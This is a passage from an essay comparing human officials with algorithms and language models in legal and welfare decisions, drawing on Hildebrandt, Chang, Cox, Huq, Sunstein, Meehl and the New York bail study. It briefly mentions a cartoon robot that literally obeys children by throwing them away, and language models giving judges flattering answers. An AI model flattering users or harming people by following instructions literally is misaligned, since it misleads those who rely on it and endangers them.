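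She is concerned with "code-driven law", legal norms or policies written as computer code. Examples include a contract that executes itself and a benefits system that stops payments when a fraud score passes a threshold. To write a norm as code, a programmer has to put it in the form "if this, then that" and settle exactly what each term covers. The programmer therefore interprets the norm once, before any claimant has applied. Ordinarily a legislature enacts a norm, officials apply it and a court can correct their reading, but in code-driven law these steps happen together.

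Hildebrandt concludes that such code scales the past and freezes the future. Programmers extend an earlier interpretation to every later case, including those nobody foresaw. They can add exceptions, but the exceptions always lag behind events. Hart similarly complained that lawyers who try to fix a word's meaning once and for all gain certainty by prejudging cases they know nothing about.

In her view, machine learning does not remove the difficulty. Engineers cannot train a model on future data, so they must assume that future cases will resemble past ones. Someone must also still decide which output triggers which response. People also change their behaviour when they learn what a system measures. If tenants discover that the office pays at eight weeks of arrears, some may stop paying rent in week six, and arrears will then be a weaker sign of hardship.

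She thinks predictability matters because people need to be able to foresee the legal consequences of what they do. But law should also be just and serve the purposes for which legislators made it, and these aims can conflict. Always putting predictability first would settle every such conflict in advance.

Ambiguity may not protect the people who most need protection. A claimant without a lawyer may do better under a crude rule she can read than under a subtle one she has no means of disputing. Hildebrandt also accepts that claimants can challenge the output of code in court as long as the system remains under the rule of law. She fears that so many would do so that legislatures would restrict their right to challenge, which is a reasonable concern but depends on a prediction about how legislatures would act.

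Language models weaken another part of her case. She was writing about norms that a programmer has to define in advance, but an office could now ask a language model whether a letter describes "exceptional hardship" without defining the phrase any more precisely than the regulation does. The office would still have to decide what follows from the model's answer and who can overrule it, so her point about the last word still holds.

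A language model can write a fluent ruling, but it may not be judging when it does so. Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished following a rule from behaving in accordance with it. A parrot trained to squawk "four" when it hears "two plus two" is not adding. Judging likewise seems to involve understanding what witnesses mean, seeing what a rule is for and standing by the reasons one gives. If a system cannot do these things, more data might improve the imitation without turning it into judgement. The claimant may not care about this where a right answer exists and someone can check it, because a reliable imitation then gives her what she is owed. In the fringe, however, the system can only imitate what judges and officials have tended to do.

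### Options on a par

A choice can be hard even when the rules make clear what to consider. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. For example, someone choosing between a career in law and a career in philosophy may think neither is better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice, but the small rise usually leaves her as undecided as before. The careers are not beyond comparison either, since she can easily see that both are better than a job she would hate. Chang concludes that "better", "worse" and "equal" do not cover all the ways options can compare.

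When options are on a par, a person's reasons do not pick one out. Chang thinks the person can then commit to one of them, and that doing so gives them a reason they did not have before. The woman who becomes a philosopher makes herself someone for whom philosophy is better, rather than calculating that it already was.

This gives defenders of human judgement a fairly precise account of what a calculation would leave out, though John Broome has argued instead that the word "better" is vague in such cases. Even if Chang is right, her account fits people choosing for themselves more easily than officials choosing for others. Suppose an official has one emergency flat and two families whose claims are on a par. She can commit herself to housing the family with a baby rather than the family with a disabled grandfather, but neither family made that commitment, and one of them goes without the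 flat because of it. The families may reasonably want the office to commit itself once, in public, and then treat later applicants in the same way. A clerk or a computer could then apply the policy. Parity is a reason for people to choose at some point in the process, but they could do so when setting the policy rather than in each case.

Daniel Innerarity, a Spanish political philosopher, makes a related argument about politics in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023). He thinks the automation of politics is limited less by morality than by what machines can do. An algorithm works well once somebody has defined success, but political decisions are largely about how to define it. A government that sets the hardship budget is deciding how much rent arrears matter compared with school meals, and it cannot work that out from more data about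 arrears.

### A judge who tosses a coin

Hart, Dworkin and Chang disagree about whether hard choices have an answer. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, asks what a judge should do when she does not know what she ought to do, and whether her uncertainty is a reason to prefer human or machine judges. Hercules is Dworkin's superhuman judge.

Cox writes about normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do that remains when all the facts are known. A driverless car might calculate exactly whom it would injure by swerving, but its owner could still be unsure whether it should swerve. Cox separates this from disagreement, because someone deciding alone can also be uncertain, and from the technical problem of value alignment, which is getting a machine to do what people intend. In a children's programme she describes, children tell a robot to make sure they never have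 to clean their playroom again, and it puts the children in the trash. The children knew what they wanted but gave a bad instruction, whereas a person with normative uncertainty does not know which instruction would be right.

Opponents of automated judging often say that people are owed an explanation that machines cannot give. Cox takes them to want an "aligned explanation", in which the reasons that justify the decision are also the reasons that produced it. Without alignment, two people alike in every respect the ruling mentions might receive different decisions because of something it leaves out. She argues that even a conscientious and rational judge will often fail to give an aligned explanation.

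She makes the argument with an invented case, *Primo v. Turner*. Turner, a security researcher, sees an empty driverless car heading out of control towards a crowded junction. She can hack into it, but can only make it turn right, where Primo is cycling. She does so, the car hits Primo, and he sues her. The judge thinks two complete theories of how he ought to decide are equally likely to be correct. Under one, Turner has to pay, because necessity is no defence against a claim for damages by someone whose body she used merely as a means of saving others. Under the other, public necessity is a complete defence and Primo loses. Under either theory, ruling for the wrong party would be an obvious and serious mistake.

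Nothing favours either ruling, so it is rational for the judge to toss a coin. Suppose Turner wins the toss. Cox argues that the judge should not mention the coin in his opinion. An opinion that presented the case as a toss-up would be obviously wrong on both theories, since the case is clear on each of them. The judge therefore knows that this opinion would be a mistake, even though he does not know which theory is correct. He writes instead that public necessity is a complete defence. This properly justifies the ruling, although Turner won because of the coin toss.

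Cox thinks the problem is not limited to coin tosses. It also arises if the judge breaks the tie by asking which party could better bear the loss, or if he is more confident in one theory than the other and weighs the risks. In easy cases, all the theories he takes seriously may recommend the same ruling, so his opinion does not reveal which he follows. None of this depends on hidden prejudice or on whether the human mind is a black box. Cox concludes that the demand for aligned explanations gives no reason to prefer human judges.

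This conclusion removes an advantage that people claim for judges, but does not give one to machines. It also holds only if neither of the judge's theories allows him to admit doubt. A welfare office's guidance, by contrast, might recognise close claims. An official could then write that she found a claim close without contradicting any view of hardship that she takes seriously.

That possibility matters to the argument from undecidability, which relied on an official who refuses a claim but notes that she might have paid it. If Cox is right, a rational judge sometimes has good reason to omit that note, and the record then leaves out the alternative, just as it does when an algorithm produces a score. Courts with several judges can partly remedy this, because a dissenting judge can set out the other answer in full even when the majority writes as though the matter were clear.

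### Knowing what "better" means

Cox then turns to the better-decision argument, which she takes mainly from the legal scholars Aziz Huq and Cary Coglianese. She objects that it assumes people know what a better decision would be. When they do not know, they tend to assume they should pick the most plausible standard and build it into the machine. She thinks this second assumption is irrational as well as risky.

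Suppose engineers are 51 per cent confident in a theory that permits a ruling for either party and 49 per cent confident in one that permits only a ruling for the plaintiff. A machine that follows only the first theory might rule for the defendant, with a 49 per cent chance of being wrong, even though a ruling for the plaintiff would be acceptable on both theories. Or suppose they are 90 per cent confident in a theory on which ruling for the plaintiff is a minor mistake and 10 per cent confident in one on which ruling for the defendant is a huge mistake. A machine that follows the likelier theory would rule for the defendant, which avoids the minor mistake but carries a 10 per cent risk of the huge one.

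The hardship claim illustrates the size of the effect. An official is 60 per cent confident in view A, on which the payments are for sudden misfortune and families should bear the cost of caring for parents. She is 40 per cent confident in view B, on which the payments are meant to stop people losing their homes. Refusing the claim is slightly better than paying it on view A, but disastrous on view B. If she can put numbers on this, they might look as follows.

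| | Value on view A (60%) | Value on view B (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1: refuse | 10 | −50 | −14 |
| Option 2: pay | 8 | 10 | 8.8 |

The expected value of an option is the sum of its values on each view, each multiplied by her confidence in that view. This comes to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−50) = −14 for refusing and 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.8 for paying. An office that adopted view A in advance because it was more likely would refuse the claim, since 10 is more than 8, while an official who took her doubt into account would pay. Refusing would have the higher expected value only if she were more than about 97 per cent confident in view A.

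### Whether the sum makes sense

The calculation assumes that ten points on view A are worth as much as ten points on view B, but neither view guarantees that. Someone who holds view A might think that wasting public money is a grave wrong and that the two points between refusing and paying represent a large difference in value. If each point on view A were worth 21 points on view B, refusing would score higher than paying. The official cannot use either view to work out how many points on one equal a point on the other, because each measures value only in its own terms. Some views might imply only that refusing is better than paying, not by how much.

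Cox acknowledges the problem and says that nobody has solved it. It does not affect all her examples equally. The machine that ignores a ruling acceptable on both theories makes a mistake whether or not the theories share a common scale. But the claim that one mistake is huge and the other minor needs at least a rough common scale. Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, also deny that moral uncertainty matters in the way these examples suppose. They would say that if refusing the claimant is wrong, it is wrong however confident the official was in view A.

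A more practical objection is that a computer could do this sum. It could store several views and the office's confidence in each, and choose the option with the highest expected value. Cox herself considers this possibility. She notes that computer scientists already recognise the danger of giving a machine one fixed objective, and that some have begun to design systems that are uncertain about their objectives. In an "assistance game", a machine pursues a person's goals without being given those goals at the start, so it acts cautiously and asks questions. She thinks such machines might be suitable even for adjudication, provided they work in conversation with people.

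She also suggests that judges could use language models to test their principles for conflicts. But she warns that judges may become overconfident if they get flattering answers, and that they may lose some of their skills if they rely on the models.

Asking an official does not guarantee an answer, since the official may be just as unsure, but it does keep the system from acting as though the matter were settled. The hardship office could program its system to refer a claim to an official whenever a small gain on one view would mean a large loss on another. The claimant's file would be referred, because refusing her gains two points on view A and loses sixty on view B. A model that reduced the file to 0.58 would not show this conflict. Cox's argument therefore counts against machines with a single view built in, not against machines in general. An official who always acts on her favourite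 theory makes the same mistake, and so may a legislature that passes the eight-week rule.

### How much to decide at once

Cox proposes that people ask how much they should decide at once, which she calls the scope of choice, rather than whether a human or a machine decides better. She illustrates scope with the difference between a set menu and ordering à la carte. People who adopt an ordinary rule-based or trained system settle thousands of cases together, whereas they can settle cases one by one if they leave decisions to officials.

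Deciding many cases at once is sometimes sensible for people too. Driving instructors teach learners not to swerve for squirrels, because a driver who stops to think about each one is likely to crash. The rule works badly for kangaroos, but a driver who seldom meets one may still be safer following the rule. People expect a judge, by contrast, to confront the hard case. She may also find it easier to decide one case than to choose a principle for all of them, and she can learn from a new case that a principle she thought secure is doubtful.

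The scope of choice can change the result. Cox borrows an example from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who studied how panels of judges vote, and it can be adapted to the hardship office. Suppose the office pays only if the hardship is exceptional and the claimant did not cause it. An official finds three views of the claim equally plausible. On the first, both conditions hold. On the second, the hardship is exceptional, but the claimant caused it by spending her savings. On the third, she did not cause it, but it is not exceptional, because looking after a parent is ordinary. If the official decides each condition separately, each has a two-thirds chance of being met, so she accepts both and pays. If she decides the same claim as a whole, the claimant has only a one-third chance of qualifying, so the official refuses.

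Cox offers no general method for choosing the scope, and her comparison of driving with judging leaves welfare offices somewhere in between. They handle too many claims to treat each one as a landmark case, yet someone can lose her home because of a mistaken refusal. Unlike a driver, an office also has reasons to decide claims together, because it owes similar treatment to similar claimants and they need to know roughly what to expect. Its staff may also be uncertain how much weight to give equal treatment against attention to the individual.

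### Sorting the decisions

Whether fallibility counts against human judgement depends partly on the kind of decision an office has to make. Many decisions have a right answer that someone can check, such as whether a claimant is eight weeks behind with her rent. There is a strong reason to give these decisions to whichever person or machine makes fewer mistakes. If Dworkin is right, most hard cases also have a right answer, but nobody can check it in the same way. Accuracy still matters in these cases, but agreement with past decisions is not enough to show that officials or models are more accurate.

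Other decisions have several permissible answers, either because the rule does not settle the case, as Hart thought could happen, or because the options are on a par. An official who chooses one of them has not made a mistake, and a model that would have chosen another is not more accurate. She can still get the facts wrong, act from spite or choose something outside the permissible range. Within that range, the choice between a person and a machine has to rest on grounds other than accuracy, such as whether claimants receive equal treatment and who has the authority to make decisions that bind the office.

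Often nobody knows whether a decision has one right answer or several. The claim based on caring for a father is like this, and philosophers are unlikely to settle the question before the official has to decide. An official who assumes there is one right answer may apply a doubtful standard to everyone as if it were a fact, while one who assumes several answers are permissible may excuse a refusal that was wrong. An official can reduce both risks by looking for an option that would be tolerable on every view she takes seriously, and by preferring a mistake that the office can later correct. A mistaken payment costs the office some money, but a claimant who is wrongly refused may lose her flat before anyone finds the mistake.

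## The view that human error gives no reason to prefer humans

Suppose an official at the hardship office misjudges the claim of the woman who took in her sick father, and refuses money she should have received. She owes the same rent as if a model had refused her. Critics of the argument from undecidability start from cases like this to argue that officials' fallibility is no reason to prefer them, though some critics make much stronger claims than others.

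The weak form of this view is only that human error does not show that humans should decide, even if it leaves room for other outcomes. A coin toss also leaves room for other outcomes, and nobody concludes that offices should decide by tossing coins. A defender of human judgement needs a further reason, such as that officials use their discretion well, or that the state owes people a decision by someone who can answer for it.

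The weak form of this view removes one reason for preferring officials without giving any reason to prefer a model. Someone could accept it and still want humans to decide every claim, perhaps because they agree with Susienka that a person should bear the moral weight of a grave decision.

According to the strong form, decisions should go to whichever decider does better on named criteria, such as accuracy, equal treatment, speed and ease of correction. This is the better-decision argument with the criteria spelled out. The better decider may be an official for one class of decisions and a model for another. Anyone who accepts the strong form must also accept the weak form, because under the strong form an official's fallibility matters only if it affects her results.

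### From a human decision to a better one

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, asks what could justify a rule like Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. People choose the data and the goal of every trained model, so every model would already satisfy a right to *some* human involvement. A meaningful right must therefore be a right to human judgement after the model has classified someone. Huq examines four possible grounds for it: that humans are more accurate overall, that people have an interest in taking part and giving their reasons, that the state owes them reasoned and individual treatment, and that human decisions benefit the wider legal system. He concludes that none of these supports a general right.

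Where machines suit the task, Huq tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Statisticians call a score calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 60 in every 100 claims scored at 0.60 turn out to deserve payment. Huq uses the term more broadly, to mean that a tool does not rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards. He leaves the question of when such a tool also satisfies due process, privacy and equality to later work.

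Cary Coglianese, who teaches law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, defends Huq in *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay for The Regulatory Review. He argues that if machines work better in the ways that matter, there is at least an initial case against any right to a worse decision by a human. He also expects that people may one day claim a right to machine decisions. The right in his title differs slightly from Huq's, because a model could meet every industry standard and still decide worse than the officials it replaced. A right to the better decision would then favour the officials.

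Sunstein supports algorithms because human judgement is biased and noisy. In *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), a lecture published by the Blog of the APA, he said that cognitive biases can strongly affect even people whose job is to avoid them, so training alone may not remove them. According to The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), he argues that public agencies should weigh an algorithm's costs against its benefits, and that they will gain most where officials are likely to err and the algorithm is not.

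Sunstein also makes concessions that matter for the strong form of this view. In a 2024 article quoted at length by the blog Conversable Economist, he cites work on bail in which an algorithm outperformed 90 per cent of judges but the best 10 per cent outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they used information it lacked. An office should therefore compare the particular people and systems it could use, rather than humans and machines in general. Sunstein adds that people may reasonably keep a decision for themselves because they enjoy deciding or want the responsibility. That is a good reason for someone to choose her own investments, but not for an official to keep a decision about whether someone else can pay her rent.

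### Fallible on both sides

If both humans and algorithms can err, fallibility alone cannot show which to choose. A claimant who learns that officials wrongly refuse six claims in a hundred cannot tell whether to prefer them until she learns how many the model wrongly refuses. Coglianese and Lai develop the point by describing government as already driven by algorithms, those of the human brain and those by which legislatures, courts and agencies reach collective decisions. This stretches the word "algorithm", since nobody can run an official's brain on a computer, but it is a useful reminder that an office adopting a model replaces an existing procedure that has its own faults.

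Solove and Matsumi use the same logic against enthusiasts for automation. They say that comparing human with machine decisions is like comparing apples with oranges, "not rotten apples to fresh ones". A model gives more weight to factors that an office can count than to those it cannot. It may predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but it cannot determine how much that risk should add to a sentence. Solove and Matsumi also doubt that a sentence can be "accurate", because its proper length depends on the purpose of punishment.

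Their objection defeats the argument that the office should buy a model because officials are bad, but not the strong form, because different things can still be compared by a shared criterion. A shopper can compare apples and oranges by price, and an office can count how often officials and models get a claimant's arrears wrong. Whoever makes the comparison must still say which errors matter most. Suppose the office tests both on 1,000 past claims that depended only on arrears and savings, so that auditors could establish the right answers.

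| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | All errors | Cost if a refusal counts as 3 payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 60 | 50 | 110 | 230 |
| Model | 80 | 10 | 90 | 250 |

The model makes fewer errors than the officials, but it denies more people money they are due. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, the officials do better, with a weighted total of 230 (60 × 3 + 50) against the model's 250 (80 × 3 + 10). The two are level if a refusal is twice as bad. Lowering the model's threshold might reverse the result again. Which of them decides better therefore depends on how the errors are weighted, and Cox would add that whoever sets the weights may not know which are right.

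### The people whom errors harm

Proponents of the better-decision argument often appeal to the victims of human error, but the best-known stories are about victims of machines. Huq retells one from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor, and she could not get federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into the result. The story seems to show that everyone should have access to such a person.

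Huq replies that a rule has to suit everyone it affects, including people whom nobody writes about. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, responded to community pressure by giving up a highly effective model for finding defective water pipes and going back to human choices, which found far fewer. The households whose pipes the city then missed were victims of human decisions, but they had no refusal letter to show a journalist. Huq concludes that we should ask whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed, and not only whether it made a mistake in her case. Criminal courts likewise accept that a sound procedure will sometimes convict an innocent person.

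This answer creates a problem for his side, because if a claimant gains nothing from being wronged by a human official, she also gains nothing from the low error rate of a model that wronged her. A low error rate gives each person a better chance of a correct answer before the decision, but someone who has already received a wrong one needs the error found and corrected. A defender of the strong form can accommodate her by making ease of correction one of the criteria, but then the most accurate decider may not be the best one.

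In his Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq's example of a disastrous system is MiDAS, which Michigan introduced in 2013 to handle unemployment claims. Of 40,195 claims that the system alone marked as fraudulent, roughly 85 per cent were not. When officials worked with the system, about 44 per cent of the fraud findings were false. Huq calls this only a little better than flipping a coin and asks whether any affordable method could catch fraud without accusing honest people.

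For an honest claimant, though, the difference between 85 and 44 per cent is large. The two groups of claims may have differed, so the figures do not prove that the officials caused the improvement. But they make it risky to rely on Huq's general claim that adding human review to an algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. That claim is more plausible for a good model than for a very bad one, and an office may not know which kind it has bought.

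### Mercy, prejudice and equal treatment

An official with discretion to bend a rule out of pity can also bend it out of dislike. Huq accepts that some people want a human decision because they hope for mercy, but he thinks this cannot be the basis of a right, since nobody is entitled to mercy. He also cites the United States sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. Federal judges once had to follow them, but in 2005 the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion by making the guidelines advisory. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

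Huq admits that differences between judges are not bad in themselves, because we can't call a difference unjustified without first explaining why we punish. Racial disparities between similar offenders are much harder to defend. The example does not show that giving judges latitude always produces such disparities, but anyone defending latitude has to consider them as well as the merciful decisions.

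Solove and Matsumi reply that inconsistency has some virtues, because bias does less harm when it is inconsistent and varied decisions may reflect real disagreement in a society about what is fair. If one of the hardship office's five officials always refuses single fathers, a single father who applies has a four in five chance of reaching someone else, but a model biased against single fathers lowers the score of every one who applies.

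They are right about how far the harm spreads, but the office may detect the model's bias more easily than the official's. It can run 500 files through the model twice, changing only the sex of the parent, and compare the scores in an afternoon. To detect the official's prejudice, it would have to compare many of her decisions with her colleagues', and she could behave well while someone was watching. An untested model is therefore more dangerous than one bad official, but an office that tests its model and acts on the result may protect single fathers better. Sunstein's case for "properly constructed" algorithms depends on offices doing both.

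### Hearings, doubt and reversal

Defenders of undecidability value an official's ability to hear something unexpected, doubt her decision and change it later. But her doubts help a claimant only if the office keeps records and allows appeals. A critic can also argue that these abilities belong largely to institutions, since an office can reopen a refusal that nobody doubted when it was made.

Huq concedes that human decisions can keep legal criteria open. Like Hildebrandt, he thinks this may let the law adapt, and he adds that it may keep lawmakers from having the only say in what the law means. But he sees no reason why the capacity for correction must lie in a human decision in each case, because a political system can provide it elsewhere.

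Coglianese is also sceptical about the dignity of hearings. An official who deals with a claimant in a few minutes may humiliate her, disclose her troubles or take a dislike to her, whereas a machine has no contempt for her. He adds that many people like automated services, citing an eBay system for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are apparently more inclined to return than those who never had a dispute. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a welfare claimant, unlike an eBay customer, cannot go elsewhere. Some claimants may still prefer a form to an interview, which an office could find out by asking them.

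Huq considers a compromise in which only people whom a model places just on the wrong side of a threshold could appeal to a human. The hardship claimant, who scored 0.58 against a threshold of 0.60, would qualify. Huq rejects the idea because undeserving people would appeal too, people with money and education would appeal more often, and no reviewer can reliably tell honest appellants from dishonest ones. He also argues that if the law lists the facts that count, a new fact cannot change the result, and that if the model leaves out something relevant, its designers should add it for everyone instead of correcting one case at a time.

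These are good reasons against such appeals where the rule lists every fact that counts and a wrong reversal can do serious harm, as when a court releases someone who then commits a violent crime. They are much weaker here, because the phrase "exceptional hardship" does not list the facts that count and one undeserved payment costs the office a limited sum. Adding a field for sick parents would help next year's claimants, but it would not stop the landlord from evicting this claimant. The compromise also has a flaw that Huq does not stress. The model measures closeness to the threshold using only the facts it has, so a claimant whose most important fact is missing may score 0.30 and get no appeal.

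Even if institutions provide the hearing, people may still have to conduct it. The critic has shown that the first decision-maker need not be the person who listens, doubts and reverses the decision, but not that the process could do without such a person.

### The same test for people

Jason Collins's satire *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, published by Behavioral Scientist, is set in a world where algorithms have always made the important decisions and organisations are starting to use people. The narrator proposes four principles for human decision-makers, who should avoid bias, be transparent, be consistent and perform at least as well as the algorithms they replace. People fail on all four, partly because nobody can inspect the experiences that trained them and two people often give different answers to the same case. The narrator recommends keeping people away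 from decisions until somebody solves these problems.

The joke exposes a habit of asking for proof that anything new works and excusing whatever was there before. If the hardship office applied Collins's principles evenly, it would begin with a noise audit of its officials. It would also send officials pairs of files that differed only in the claimant's name, check a sample of their decisions a year later, and ask for evidence that an official who reviews the model's scores improves on them. An office that demands these tests of a model but has never run them on its staff does not know which is better. People also often demand more explanation from a machine than from an official.

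The one good reason to test a model harder than an official is that a single model may decide every claim, so one fault can affect thousands of people before anyone notices, while an official's faults affect only the claimants she sees. The same reason applies to anything that operates on that scale, including a badly drafted rule that every official must follow. Collins's narrator is not even-handed either. He says that algorithms give the same decision every time "provided we correctly measure and code the inputs", which assumes away the main difficulty in the hardship claimant's case.

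### Real deciders and ideal ones

A recent exchange about organisations shows how easily supporters of either human or algorithmic judgement can compare the best of the kind they prefer with the worst of the other. Jemielniak (2026), in *The Optimization Trap*, argues that AI often makes organisations less rational even while it improves their predictions. In his view, a rational organisation pursues its goal efficiently, but it also notices when its categories do not fit a case and asks whether the goal is worth pursuing.

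He describes four ways in which AI weakens these abilities. It replaces a goal with something measurable, as when a healthcare algorithm used spending on patients to estimate how ill they were and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the healthcare system had spent less. Staff defer to its output. It strips cases of their context, so a welfare system may reject a homeless applicant for lacking a fixed address. Its precise answers discourage people from asking whether they have posed the right question. The first criticism also applies to the hardship model, which uses officials' past grants as a measure of hardship.

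Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique* (2026), replies that Jemielniak compares AI with an idealised picture of human judgement. She argues that human organisations also correct small mistakes without questioning their aims, and let routine obscure warnings. Her examples include the *Challenger* disaster, which Amoore used to show how managers lose sight of doubt. Przegalinska does not deny that the healthcare algorithm did harm, but she sees this as a reason to choose better measures and audit them. She asks for a symmetrical comparison of how people actually work in organisations and how organisations actually use AI.

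Her criticism is fair, because Jemielniak lists abilities that people can have but does not show how often an overworked official exercises them. But her own side makes the same mistake about machines. She writes that "well-designed systems, appropriately situated" can support good judgement, but an office can learn little from this about the system a supplier is offering it. Huq says that people like Taylor are due "a better machine decision rather than a reliably unreliable human one", which compares officials as they are with a machine that somebody still has to build.

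Huq and Coglianese could answer that machines are easier to improve, since engineers can correct a bias once for every future case, whereas an office has to retrain its officials one by one. That may be true, but it is a prediction, and an office should test it. An office choosing for this year should compare its present officials with the model it can buy. If it is planning reforms, it should compare what each could do with the same budget. For example, £200,000 might pay for a model with regular audits, or for more time on each claim and a second reader for every close refusal. Comparing the audited model with the present, hurried officials would mainly show the effect of the extra money.

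### Combining the two

Many people hope to avoid choosing between human and algorithmic judgement by having a model advise an official. Solove and Matsumi think proponents of this "Better Together Argument" underestimate how badly the two can work together. They cite Ben Green, who studies government algorithms and notes that an office uses a model for consistency and an official for flexibility, but seldom tells the official which should prevail when they conflict. She may give too much weight to whatever the model emphasises. She may also have to justify herself at length if she departs from the score, but not if she follows it.

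Warning people about a score's limits may not be enough. *State v. Loomis* required that Wisconsin judges receive a written caution about the limits of the risk score. Solove and Matsumi report that Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača gave people the same caution in an experiment and found no significant effect on their decisions. In the hardship office, an official who sees a score of 0.58 before she opens the file may spend her time on the arrears and savings that produced it and never ask who else lives in the flat.

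Huq is equally sceptical about combining officials and models, because he thinks officials who override a good model usually make its results worse. He would rather audit the model than let officials correct it case by case, whereas Solove and Matsumi would rather restrict the model. Neither conclusion follows from the difficulty of combining the two, because an office that cannot combine them well still has to find out which does better alone. It could also give them separate tasks, for example by having a computer add up the arrears and an official decide what counts as exceptional.

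### What each form implies for the hardship claim

On the weak form, a defender of human judgement cannot say that the office should keep its officials because one of them might have paid the claimant, but can say that an official can telephone her and learn about her father. That reason rests on something officials do well, and the office can check whether they make such calls. The weak form also does not support a manager's case for buying the model because officials make mistakes.

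Under the strong form of the view, the office must state its criteria and then divide the claim into parts. For the arrears, which anyone can check, it should use the human or the algorithm, whichever makes fewer or less harmful errors. Whether looking after a parent makes her hardship exceptional is partly a question of value. Huq and Coglianese are two of the leading critics of a right to a human decision, but Huq says that machines are not at present suited to decisions with an ethical or normative component, and Coglianese allows that they may do worse than humans at fundamental value choices. Their arguments therefore do not justify settling this part of her claim by the score of 0.58.

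Huq's position is less stable than this suggests, because he also thinks that a vague standard, applied thousands of times, tends to turn into narrower rules that a machine could follow. If the office has refused carers for ten years, he might regard the question as settled in practice. But the model would then repeat a value judgement that perhaps nobody has ever defended. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes that anyone assessing such a rule consider individualisation, uncertainty and harm, which offers a way to identify claimants for whom this matters. The claimant has a strong case on all three: the model leaves out the fact that sets her apart, few past files can closely resemble hers, and she may lose the flat if she is wrongly refused.

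The strong form could still require the office to use a language model even to decide what is exceptional, a conclusion that defenders of human judgement will reject. This would follow if a future model did better on every criterion the office could name. It might take account of her father, give reasons that hold up on appeal, treat carers more evenly than officials do and answer within a day. Anyone who still objected would have to name a criterion the office had missed, or argue that the claimant is owed a human decision however well the system performs.

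## What is known about human and algorithmic error

To compare the errors of officials and models, researchers have to decide what counts as an error and find out when one has happened. They have made such comparisons since the first half of the twentieth century, starting with predictions that could later be checked, such as whether a prisoner would break parole.

### Clinicians and formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty early comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In each, professionals used people's files to predict their outcomes, and a simple formula was used to predict the same outcomes from a few items of information. The formula was at least as accurate in nearly every study. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were clearly more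 accurate in almost half of them and about as accurate as the professionals in most of the others. The professionals were clearly more accurate in eight.

In the median study, formulas were slightly more accurate than clinicians. Conversable Economist quotes Sunstein's figures, which are 73 per cent correct for formulas and 68 per cent for clinicians. At those rates, a formula would get 50 more cases right than a clinician in every 1,000, but would still get 270 wrong.

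Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview. This weakens the hope that an official will decide better after telephoning a claimant, since a conversation can give misleading impressions as well as facts. But Meehl saw that a single fact can sometimes justify overriding a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The illness of the hardship claimant's father may be such a fact. Meehl and his colleagues later argued that clinicians left to themselves see too many exceptions, so an office would need to know how often its officials' exceptions are justified.

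### Bail in New York

Bail hearings in New York City provided a much larger test. Judges decided whether defendants should await trial at home or in jail, and state law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on several hundred thousand past cases to predict that risk. Judges had released almost half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of these released defendants missed a court date.

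The researchers then simulated what would happen if the model chose whom to release. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, quotes their main results: crime could fall by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the number of people in jail, or jailing could fall by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. "Crime" in the New York simulation mainly means failing to appear in court.

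These are large gains, but they are hard to verify because a person in jail cannot miss a court date. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 105 of them fail to appear. A model would also release 700, but it would detain 100 of the people the judge released and release 100 of those she detained. If 40 of the failures were among the 100 it would detain, 65 remain among the 600 people both would release. The total under the model would be 65 plus the number of failures among the 100 newly released people, which is unknown.

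| Failures among the 100 newly released | Total under the model | Compared with the judge's 105 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 | 30 fewer |
| 40 | 105 | the same |
| 60 | 125 | 20 more |

The model does better only if fewer than 40 of these 100 people would have failed to appear, which nobody could observe because the judge detained them. A researcher can estimate the number from released defendants with similar records. If 10 per cent of those defendants missed court, the model seems to prevent 30 failures. But the judge may have detained the 100 for reasons that are not in the records. If several told her that they planned to leave the state, released defendants with similar records are a poor guide to what they would have done. If she detained them because she disliked their tattoos, the estimate may be about right.

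Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. The courts assigned cases more or less at random, so both kinds of judge saw similar defendants. Suppose the judge who released 700 people is lenient, and a strict colleague releases 600 of a similar 1,000, and 85 of those 600 fail to appear. The model can start with the lenient judge's 700 and detain the 100 it considers riskiest. If those 100 account for 40 failures, 65 of the remaining 600 fail to appear, which is 20 fewer than under the strict judge. The outcomes for the model's 600 are known because the lenient judge released all of them.

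In New York, the model did better than strict judges on this kind of test, which is good evidence that it could choose more accurately which additional defendants to detain. The test is weaker evidence about people whom even lenient judges jailed, and the main simulation had to rely on estimates for them.

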